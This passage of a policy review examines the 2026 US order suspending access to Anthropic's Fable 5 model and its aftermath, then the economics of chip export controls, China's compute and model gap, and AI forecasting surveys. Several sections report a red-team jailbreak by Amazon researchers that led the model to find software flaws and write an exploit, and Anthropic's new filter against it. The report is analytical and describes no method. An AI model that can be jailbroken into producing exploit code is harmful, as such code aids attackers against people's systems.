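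The letter cited two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, known as section 744.22(b), that lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sees several problems with relying on them:

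- The department had never before treated a model as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule covered a model's weights, the trained numbers that someone would need to run a copy.
- Anthropic's customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely in this way is not an export.
- The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, which makes it an odd basis for a rule that also covers a Canadian accountant.

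The last problem matters less if the models could help foreign spies, because anyone with an account might pass on the models' answers. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give the department a factual basis for its concern. But the letter did not say what technology the models were needed to develop, produce or use, and that is part of the legal definition of controlled technology.

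Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

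No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore make the same argument again, with no ruling for or against it. When BIS restricted remote access to computing power in November, it based the rule on chip exports, which was legally safer.

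### Arguments for and against the order

The government says it asked Anthropic for a fix before issuing the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to repair or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness". On this view, the order was a last resort, and Anthropic itself had said the model behind Fable 5 was exceptionally good at hacking.

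Officials may have had another reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It is unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access during their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software weaknesses and write code exploiting one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that less capable models found the same weaknesses and that all eight models the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models instead.

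Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report after receiving it from Anthropic, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions people need to ask when defending a computer system. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

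These replies don't fully answer the government's concern. A harmless jailbreak can still be a warning if it suggests that a better one would unlock the abilities Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic says testers had found no universal jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it expects someone eventually will. So the two sides disagreed partly about the evidence and partly about how much risk justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

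Other critics objected to the procedure. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with clear standards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less willing to tell the government about their models.

Some observers suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, although a narrower case about another rule was still pending, according to Michigan Public's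 *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That ruling concerned a different department and does not establish whether the June order was lawful.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's own warnings for the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had encouraged controls but called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

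### The terms for restoring access

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let American organisations on a list, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who had been unable to work with the company's best model for two weeks, so the exemption mattered for research as well as sales. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

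The letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement altogether. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm had represented Legion LegalTech, but anyone can check this criticism against the letter.

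Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some customers got back a slightly less useful product. CAISSI, then still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISSI's researchers found both extremely strong. If so, the government's own testers thought better of the original safeguards than the order implied.

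The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, assign staff to help with the testing, and set aside an unspecified amount of computing power for government research. These promises may outlast the order's direct effect on customers.

By September relations had improved. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side" because it had done what the administration asked. His wording suggests that access to a model can depend on a company's standing with officials as well as on the model's risks.

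### Informal licensing after June

Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. In it, he asked companies to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The plan was voluntary, and the text expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Companies had a strong reason to cooperate with the government after seeing what happened to Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that future models as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, calling this a short-term step towards wider availability. Axios reports that OpenAI had called the government reviews unsustainable.

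The voluntary plan was supposed to make this process more predictable. Officials finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. There is some reason to keep the tests secret, because they measure abilities useful for cyberattacks, but that doesn't explain why a company should be unable to find out whether its model is covered.

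The order's clearest effects were on release and access. It did not limit training, and Chatham House argues that restrictions imposed just before release don't slow frontier development. That is probably right for a ban of a few weeks, but a year-long ban on a finished model would leave the developer with less revenue for the next one and might make investors hesitate.

### The Democratic win of November 2026

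The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. They hold at least 259 seats in the House against 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, so the result had not changed any federal AI law by 4 December.

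Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need the support of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which would require four Republicans. Measures that already have support in both parties, such as the four chip bills that supporters want to attach to the defence budget, therefore have a better chance of becoming law.

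Democrats can act faster through investigations, because a committee majority can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent. Incoming chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, Nvidia, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. A public inquiry into the chip trade could influence the Commerce Department even if Congress passed no law, because the department restricted Megaspeed only after the scandal became public.

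Democrats have not agreed on how to organise this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

The states may act first. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Many of their candidates had promised to deal with data centres, which need local land and electricity. Their plans could conflict with an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 to curb state regulation of AI.

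A bill called the American AI Security Act would make the voluntary review of new models mandatory. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would test the most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, with a possible extension of another 30. Companies could generally release a model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, but they could release it anyway if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Mike Lawler, a Republican, a week after the election. Gottheimer had announced it in September, so the election didn't prompt it.

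A full 60-day review would delay a model longer than the June order kept Fable 5 offline. But companies would know about the delay in advance and could finish their models earlier or schedule launches around it.

Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only if the model might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have had to meet that test in court before stopping Fable 5, which would have been difficult on the evidence made public so far.

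### The EU's postponement and the White House accord

The European Union has changed its rules more slowly. Its AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The National Law Review reported that the law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The original deadline for AI in those products was August 2027.

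Companies using AI in Europe therefore got 12 to 16 more months. The delay saved money for companies that had put off preparing, but did little for those that had already paid to prepare on time. Because of this, companies may wait again before the 2027 deadline, even if the EU intends to keep it. The law left in place the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, so the delay probably had little effect on how companies train frontier models.

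Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in Washington on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, outside auditors and a board committee responsible for oversight. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. A strict auditor may well lead a company to change how it releases models, but companies can legally hire a lenient one.

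The June order had no new statute behind it either, yet it cut off public access to a model within hours. The president supports the accord and the leading companies have signed it, but it sets no penalty for ignoring it. Forecasters can therefore often learn more from what officials can do to a company that refuses than from whether a measure is called voluntary.

### Talks between the United States and China

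Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the first two meetings, they agreed to improve communication about AI risks and to extend the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). After the September meeting, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

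The announced terms commit the two governments to talk. They don't limit which models either country may train or release, or which chips it may restrict, and they don't provide for inspections or penalties. A working line of communication could still help if an AI system attacked computers in both countries and each government suspected the other.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides may prefer to build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm trade. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip restrictions and shifting politics in Washington could strain the truce.

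China is also preparing to control exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to a list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Most of the additions concern AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry allowed a month for comments.

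The part that took effect immediately requires companies to register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or transfer control of one to a foreign owner, including in deals already in progress. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants to collect information before it decides what to license. The ministry can add other kinds of transfer later, and exporting a model is harder to define than exporting gallium. A strict final rule could reduce the supply of Chinese open-weight models, which many foreign companies use because no American order can switch them off. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall behind as newer models came out.

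## Measured effects on firms, innovation and the gap between the United States and China

Nobody can observe how companies would have done without a chip rule, so economists estimate its effect by comparing a company's share price just after the rule with its price a few days earlier, or by comparing companies the rule covered with similar ones it did not.

### Two ways to estimate an effect

An event study tests whether a company's share price moved in response to news. Researchers estimate how the share usually moves with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual movement around the announcement. The difference is the abnormal return. If the market fell by 1% and a share that normally moves one-for-one with it fell by 4%, the abnormal return is −3%.

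Share prices reflect only investors' guesses about future profits, and they show the effect of an announcement only if the news is a surprise. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, points out that the press reported likely controls on high-bandwidth memory six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024. Investors had probably allowed for much of the effect by then, so a study of the announcement would underestimate it. Other news can also move share prices. Jensen Huang left and rejoined Nvidia in the same month as the remote-access rule, so nobody could confidently attribute that month's changes in Nvidia's share price to the rule.

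The other main design, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in two groups. Suppose sales rise from 100 to 105 at companies affected by a rule and from 100 to 115 at similar unaffected companies. The estimated effect of the rule is −10, even though the affected companies grew.

The estimate is right only if the restricted and unrestricted companies would have grown equally without the rule. Researchers can check whether the two groups grew at the same pace before it, but that pattern might not have continued, because governments often restrict companies in fields that are about to grow quickly. The comparison also fails if the rule affects the unrestricted companies. If they gain the customers that the restricted companies lose, the difference between the groups overstates the harm.

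### Losses among American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used both methods. They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its Entity List or on two similar lists, then used a commercial database of business relationships to find these organizations' American suppliers. The event study covers 156 of these suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022.

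Suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than expected in the 20 days after a customer's listing, with most of the fall in the first few days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. In the ten days before the announcement, the abnormal return was −0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5% to 0.3%, so there is little sign that investors knew in advance.

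Crosignani and colleagues compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size, in the same industries, that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists. Over the three years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average level. Spending on buildings and equipment did not change significantly. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary for general readers from Liberty Street Economics, interprets this as a sign that controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term prospects.

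Banks also made fewer fixed-term loans to the affected suppliers, charged them higher interest and set shorter repayment periods, but did not reduce their credit lines. Some of the effect reached diversified investors too. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns.

The suppliers gave up more business than the rules required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would resell the goods to a listed company, or that BIS would list the customers next.

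Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the lost trade had moved home or to friendly countries within three years, as supporters of controls sometimes hope it will. The suppliers had about as many American customers as before, and customers in the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia did not make up a larger share of the total.

The three-year results have some weak points. The study left out 17 of the 156 cases because the customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. This selects for cases in which investors expected harm, although including the 17 gave similar but less precise results. Some of the comparison companies may also have taken over Chinese customers from the affected suppliers.

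A larger limitation for AI is that most of the listings predate October 2022, when BIS introduced its first countrywide controls on AI chips. Losing Huawei as a customer is also different from losing the right to sell an entire class of product to China, particularly when buyers elsewhere are waiting to buy it.

### Research spending by chip companies

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to estimate how much American chipmakers' revenue, research and employment would fall if sales to China stopped, and recommends keeping controls to a minimum. The estimates depend on assumptions about how many of those sales the chipmakers could replace.

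*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared companies' research spending in the two years before and after each restriction. It covered the 30 companies that made up a leading index of semiconductor shares in September 2024, grouped by what their managers had told investors about the controls.

After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both increased their research spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose by 21% among affected companies and 12% among the others. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies increased research spending by 68% and unaffected ones by 27%. It was too early to count patents for the second period because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months.

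CSIS doesn't claim that the controls caused the extra spending. The United States restricted chips and equipment for AI data centres just as demand for them took off, so the affected companies were the ones with the most money coming in. The controls could have reduced these companies' research spending without the comparison showing it. For example, if the boom alone would have raised their spending by 80% and the controls cut that increase to 68%, they would still be 41 percentage points ahead of the other companies. The sample also favours successful companies, since one that had done badly might no longer have been in the index by 2024.

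The New York Fed and CSIS results conflict less than they seem to. The New York Fed study covered market value, sales and jobs across many industries, mostly before 2022. The CSIS study covered research budgets at 30 large chip companies, partly during the AI boom, and did not examine sales. A company can lose sales without cutting its research budget, just as the suppliers in the New York Fed study kept investing in equipment. Neither study can show how much more Nvidia would have spent on research if it had been free to sell to China, but because Nvidia had a backlog of orders, it probably lost less than an ordinary company would have.

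### Where Chinese buyers went instead

Chinese companies were better at replacing American suppliers than those suppliers were at replacing Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that companies on the BIS lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and that their number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue also rose at foreign companies that already sold to the listed companies and that American rules did not cover. However, the number of suppliers does not measure quality, because a company that replaces an American chip with a slower Chinese one still has the same number of suppliers.

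*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found a similar shift in trade statistics. It tracked monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, chipmaking equipment and materials from January 2017 to August 2024, and compared goods under American controls with goods that were not.

American chip exports to China fell by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would have reduced them. American equipment exports did not change significantly, while equipment exports to China from other producing countries rose by 66%, or more than $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. The overall increase began about eight months after the controls and lasted through the end of the data. Taiwan was the only place whose exports of both chips and equipment fell, probably because its industry is closely tied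 to American companies.

Some of the extra equipment might have gone to China anyway. The Chinese government was planning to expand chipmaking long before 2022, and Bonnet and colleagues note that the country's production capacity kept growing. Chinese factories also had a reason to buy early, because Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. If companies only bought equipment sooner than they otherwise would have, their purchases would fall later, possibly after the data end.

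The 21% figure is also a poor measure of the supply of AI chips. The trade categories combine AI chips with many other kinds of chip. And because TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan, shipments of them to China may never have appeared in American export statistics.

### Patents by Chinese companies

The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 companies on the Entity List with similar companies from a sample of about 28,000 Chinese firms. After they were listed, companies applied for fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less often.

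The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. It was smaller for companies that already had many patents and for those in fields where China was close to the United States. This suggests that the Entity List did much of its damage by breaking up research partnerships, even though its licence requirements are for goods.

The effects spread to companies that were not on the list. Chinese companies in fields that use the restricted technologies also applied for fewer patents, while those in fields that supply them applied for slightly more. Han, Jiang and Mei found a similar pattern in a 2024 paper in *Management Science*, in which sanctioned companies and their customers suffered, but Chinese companies further up the supply chain became more productive and produced more original inventions. A company that can no longer buy an American component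 has to find someone in China to develop one, so the developer gains a customer.

Not every study finds that innovation declined among the sanctioned companies. Bonnet and colleagues cite work in which Chinese companies that had relied on American imports became more innovative after the United States restricted those imports. The results may differ because the studies use different companies, years and patent offices. More patents can also be a sign of trouble, because a company that used to buy a part may patent its own version that is worse and more expensive.

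*How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, supports this explanation. It describes an earlier draft of the paper by Han and colleagues, which looked at how far American and Chinese technology had separated in general. Chinese companies in fields with more decoupling obtained more patents at first, but were less productive and less valuable after two to three years. SCCEI attributes this to the cost of reinventing technology they could previously have bought or copied. American companies lost about half as much value, and their innovation did not detectably change.

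Tariffs make the Entity List's effect harder to isolate. The United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, while it was adding many companies to the list. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that companies more exposed to the tariffs applied for fewer patents and that their inventions became less similar to American ones. Researchers who don't account for the tariffs could attribute both changes to export controls.

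American inventors also sought fewer patents in China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that their applications there fell by 12% to 40% in fields under American restrictions, compared with other fields. This doesn't necessarily mean that Americans invented less, since they have little reason to patent a product in a country where they can't sell it. But Cao and colleagues found that American companies with Chinese research partners produced fewer patents after the United States sanctioned companies in their field. CSIS's comparison of large chip companies would probably not have captured that decline.

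Restrictions that work by separating Chinese companies from American researchers will become less effective if those companies need American science less. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) suggests that their need is declining. It links all 6.7 million invention patents that Chinese inventors filed at home to scientific papers containing the same phrases, and counts those papers by country. Earlier work relied on citations, which were available for only about 1% of those patents. Shared phrases are weaker evidence than citations, though, because an inventor may have learned an American idea from a Chinese paper.

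Most of this research covers the years before the AI chip controls. The World Bank data, for instance, end in 2021. They show how losing American partners and parts can affect a Chinese company, but they do not cover Chinese AI laboratories after October 2022.

### Did the controls make Chinese AI more open?

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue that restrictions made open-weight models more attractive in China, because a company can run and modify such a model without depending on a foreign supplier that might cut it off.

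Jin and colleagues draw their main evidence from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often people copied projects into their own accounts in the weeks around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. Copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among users they associate with China, and by 0.012 among users they associate with the United States. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. They also compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, which helps rule out a general increase in Chinese activity as the explanation.

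There are several other possible explanations for the difference:

- Jin and colleagues inferred users' locations from the time of day. They assigned everything up to the hour beginning at 17:00 to China and everything later to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, so the Chinese group probably includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York.
- One of the four decisions was the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American factories and did not restrict China's access to computing power. However, the difference was largest around the export controls, as their argument would predict.
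- DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four decisions. Chinese programmers would have been interested in it whatever BIS had done.
- The Chinese government has encouraged open collaboration in software since at least 2015, and both countries supported open-source AI before the chip controls.

Jin and colleagues also report that, after October 2022, Chinese researchers paid more attention to techniques that save computing power. But they measured this by the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on each topic. China's total output of AI papers was growing faster than America's, so the difference could have widened even if researchers' interests hadn't changed. Comparing each topic's share of each country's papers would be a better test.

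Companies also have commercial reasons to release their models. Jin and colleagues cite Android, whose openness attracted many manufacturers and programmers. A Chinese laboratory with little reputation abroad could win users in the same way even if it had all the chips it wanted. Controls may have strengthened this motive, since a laboratory without enough chips to serve many customers gives up less by letting them run its model themselves.

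The paper mostly describes openness as "associated with" American policy, and its evidence supports no stronger claim. The paper would be more convincing if it showed that Chinese laboratories with the fewest chips opened their models first. It has better evidence that people outside China use the models. Researchers at American companies often mention Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers, but American patents almost never do, perhaps because companies' lawyers are wary of naming Chinese technology. Measuring the models' use by patents alone would therefore greatly underestimate it.

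### Estimates of China's computing power

Chinese AI companies can use chips made in China, import foreign chips legally, obtain smuggled ones or rent computing power abroad. The available estimates use different units, so they can't simply be added up.

The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic chips would make up 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The Institute for Progress estimates that computing power rented through remote access would make up as much as a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

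| Source of computing power | What is known | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | About 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, in TrendForce's projection | Covers one year's sales, not all the chips in use |
| Legal imports | Perhaps 100,000 H200s delivered, out of nearly 880,000 chips approved | A rough calculation from reported deliveries and Nvidia's revenue, and it omits earlier purchases |
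| Renting abroad | Perhaps a quarter of total capacity by the end of 2026 | A forecast that depends on an uncertain total |
| Smuggling | Individual investigations, such as the one into Megaspeed | Smugglers hide their sales, and some smuggled chips may also be rented out |

The Institute for Progress's figures imply that Chinese companies rent one unit of computing power abroad for every three they have at home in 2026, and one for every two in 2027. If capacity in China doubled in 2027, rented capacity would have to triple to reach that ratio. Singh takes the figures from a Nikkei Asia report and gives no range of error for them.

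The remote-access rule came too late to change the end-of-2026 figure much. If it works, the 2027 figure will turn out too high. The share could also fall because China gets more chips at home, for instance if Beijing lets in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

Smuggling is the hardest part to estimate, and it can be hard to distinguish from renting. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Singh reports the claim without confirming it. Even if it's true, the companies may have used chips smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia, and stopping each would require different measures.

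Market shares don't translate directly into computing power either, because chips differ so much in performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the chips under strict control with those Washington lets China buy, and calculate that the decision to allow H200 sales reduced the performance gap from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. But Beijing kept out most of the H200s, so the gap between the chips that Chinese and American laboratories actually use narrowed much less.

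### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Abiri reports that the gap in scores between American and Chinese models narrowed from 9% to 2%. Jin and colleagues cite a similar figure from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release them for download. That gap fell from 8% to 1.7% on some tests. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but Meta's Llama is American, so an American company could narrow the gap between open and closed models without affecting the one between the two countries. Both figures are too old to describe either gap in late 2026.

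Small gaps in scores are also uncertain. If two models each answer about 80% of a test's 500 questions correctly, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points either way, so a gap of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging over many tests helps, as does comparing the models question by question.

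Scores also move closer together as a test becomes too easy. If the leader goes from 60% to 95% while its rival goes from 51% to 93%, the gap falls from nine points to two. But the rival has fallen further behind when measured by mistakes, because it made about 23% more than the leader at the start and now makes 40% more.

Jin and colleagues compared 1,981 open-weight Chinese and American models on six tests, using public leaderboard scores up to March 2025. Of the models, 189 were official releases and the rest were other programmers' adaptations. The best adaptation often matched or beat the original, but the best of many versions will tend to score well partly by luck. In one comparison, a small Qwen model had 207 adaptations and a similar Llama model had only 55, which gave Qwen more chances of a high score. Some programmers may also have tuned their versions to do well on these tests.

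The gap can also be measured by how long a Chinese model takes to match an American one. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the model it was meant to rival. This measure is easier to interpret than a difference in scores, but it depends on when companies choose to release their models. If OpenAI had finished o1 several months before announcing it, the true gap was longer. The four-month figure also covers only one kind of model at one moment, so Chinese laboratories might not match the next American advance as quickly.

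The 2026 evidence on the gap is more scattered. Singh describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, as a major step towards closing the gap between open-weight models and the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, at a much lower price. Anthropic included an earlier version, Kimi K2.7, in its exploit test during the Fable 5 dispute, but every model passed, so the test can't show how far apart they are.

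Even an accurate measure of the gap between the best models would not capture a shortage of chips to run those models widely, which is the effect Lambert and Patel emphasise.

### Slowed, redirected or both?

The best evidence that export controls slowed China is how Chinese AI companies have behaved. DeepSeek has complained about the chip bans, several large internet companies bought H200s when they could, and many companies rent Nvidia chips abroad even though the US government might cut off their access. They would have little reason to do these things if they could get enough good chips at home.

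Replacing Nvidia has also taken years. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, had raised the share of those chips that worked from 20% to 40% by early 2025. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei chips, but not until 2027, more than four years after the first controls. Singh adds that other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for most of their training.

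The argument that controls redirected China is based on evidence from trade and supply chains. Chinese factories bought much more equipment from Europe and Japan, sanctioned companies found Chinese suppliers, and companies further up the supply chain produced more original inventions. Chinese AI companies moved some of their work to data centres in Southeast Asia. CSIS argues in its study of localisation that the controls have made China's push for its own chip industry more urgent and more unified.

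These findings are compatible because changing suppliers takes time and money. Companies that are redeveloping American technology may progress more slowly on AI for several years but depend less on the United States afterwards. The size of the delay is much less certain than its existence, and none of the studies of firms or patents measures it in months of AI progress.

The gap between American and Chinese models is not enough to show whether export controls worked. Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips, so the controls may have worked even if the gap is shrinking. If the gap persists, the controls may not be the reason, because American companies have also had far more money to invest.

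In early 2025, BIS officials expected the controls to have more effect as Blackwell chips spread through data centres outside China, according to Rhodium Group. Kimi K3's success seems to count against that prediction. But if DePue is right, and his claim includes Kimi K3, Moonshot developed the model on chips that the controls were supposed to keep out of its reach. K3 would then be evidence of gaps in the controls, and closing them could slow Chinese laboratories considerably. Stricter enforcement would achieve much less if Moonshot used older or Chinese chips.

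## Surveys and forecasting platforms

Thousands of people have estimated, in surveys and on forecasting websites, how likely a war is or when AI will reach some level of ability. Such forecasts interest chip designers that depend on factories in Taiwan and investors in AI laboratories. But two forecasts of the same event can differ widely because only one allows for wars, bans and other shocks.

### What AI surveys ask people to assume

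AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) told them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their answers are therefore forecasts conditional on no such disruption occurring.

The clause leaves respondents to decide what counts as a major negative disruption. A nuclear war clearly would, but a blockade that cut off TSMC's chips might not, since scientists could carry on with the chips they had. Because the clause rules out only negative disruptions, respondents should ignore a war's damage but may allow for a wartime crash programme that speeds up AI. AI Impacts told them to consider whether the machines are feasible, regardless of adoption. A law against using the machines would therefore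 not affect the forecast, but a law against building them could.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers using the same clause about disruption. Their combined forecast gave such machines a 10% chance of existing by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked a similar-sounding set of questions about when machines would be able to take over all human occupations completely, and the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. These questions did not include the clause about disruption.

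The researchers' 2047 forecast for tasks assumes no major disruption and their 2116 forecast for occupations does not, but this difference probably explains little of the 69-year gap. Suppose full automation by 2116 had a 90% chance without a disruption, and any disruption would prevent it altogether. Disruption would still need a probability of 44% to lower that chance to 50%. People probably think differently about occupations than about tasks. Their answers are also unstable, since the date for occupations was 2164 in a survey only a year earlier. Still, quoting 2047 without its condition is misleading, because the forecast is for a world without major shocks.

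The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outdoes the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

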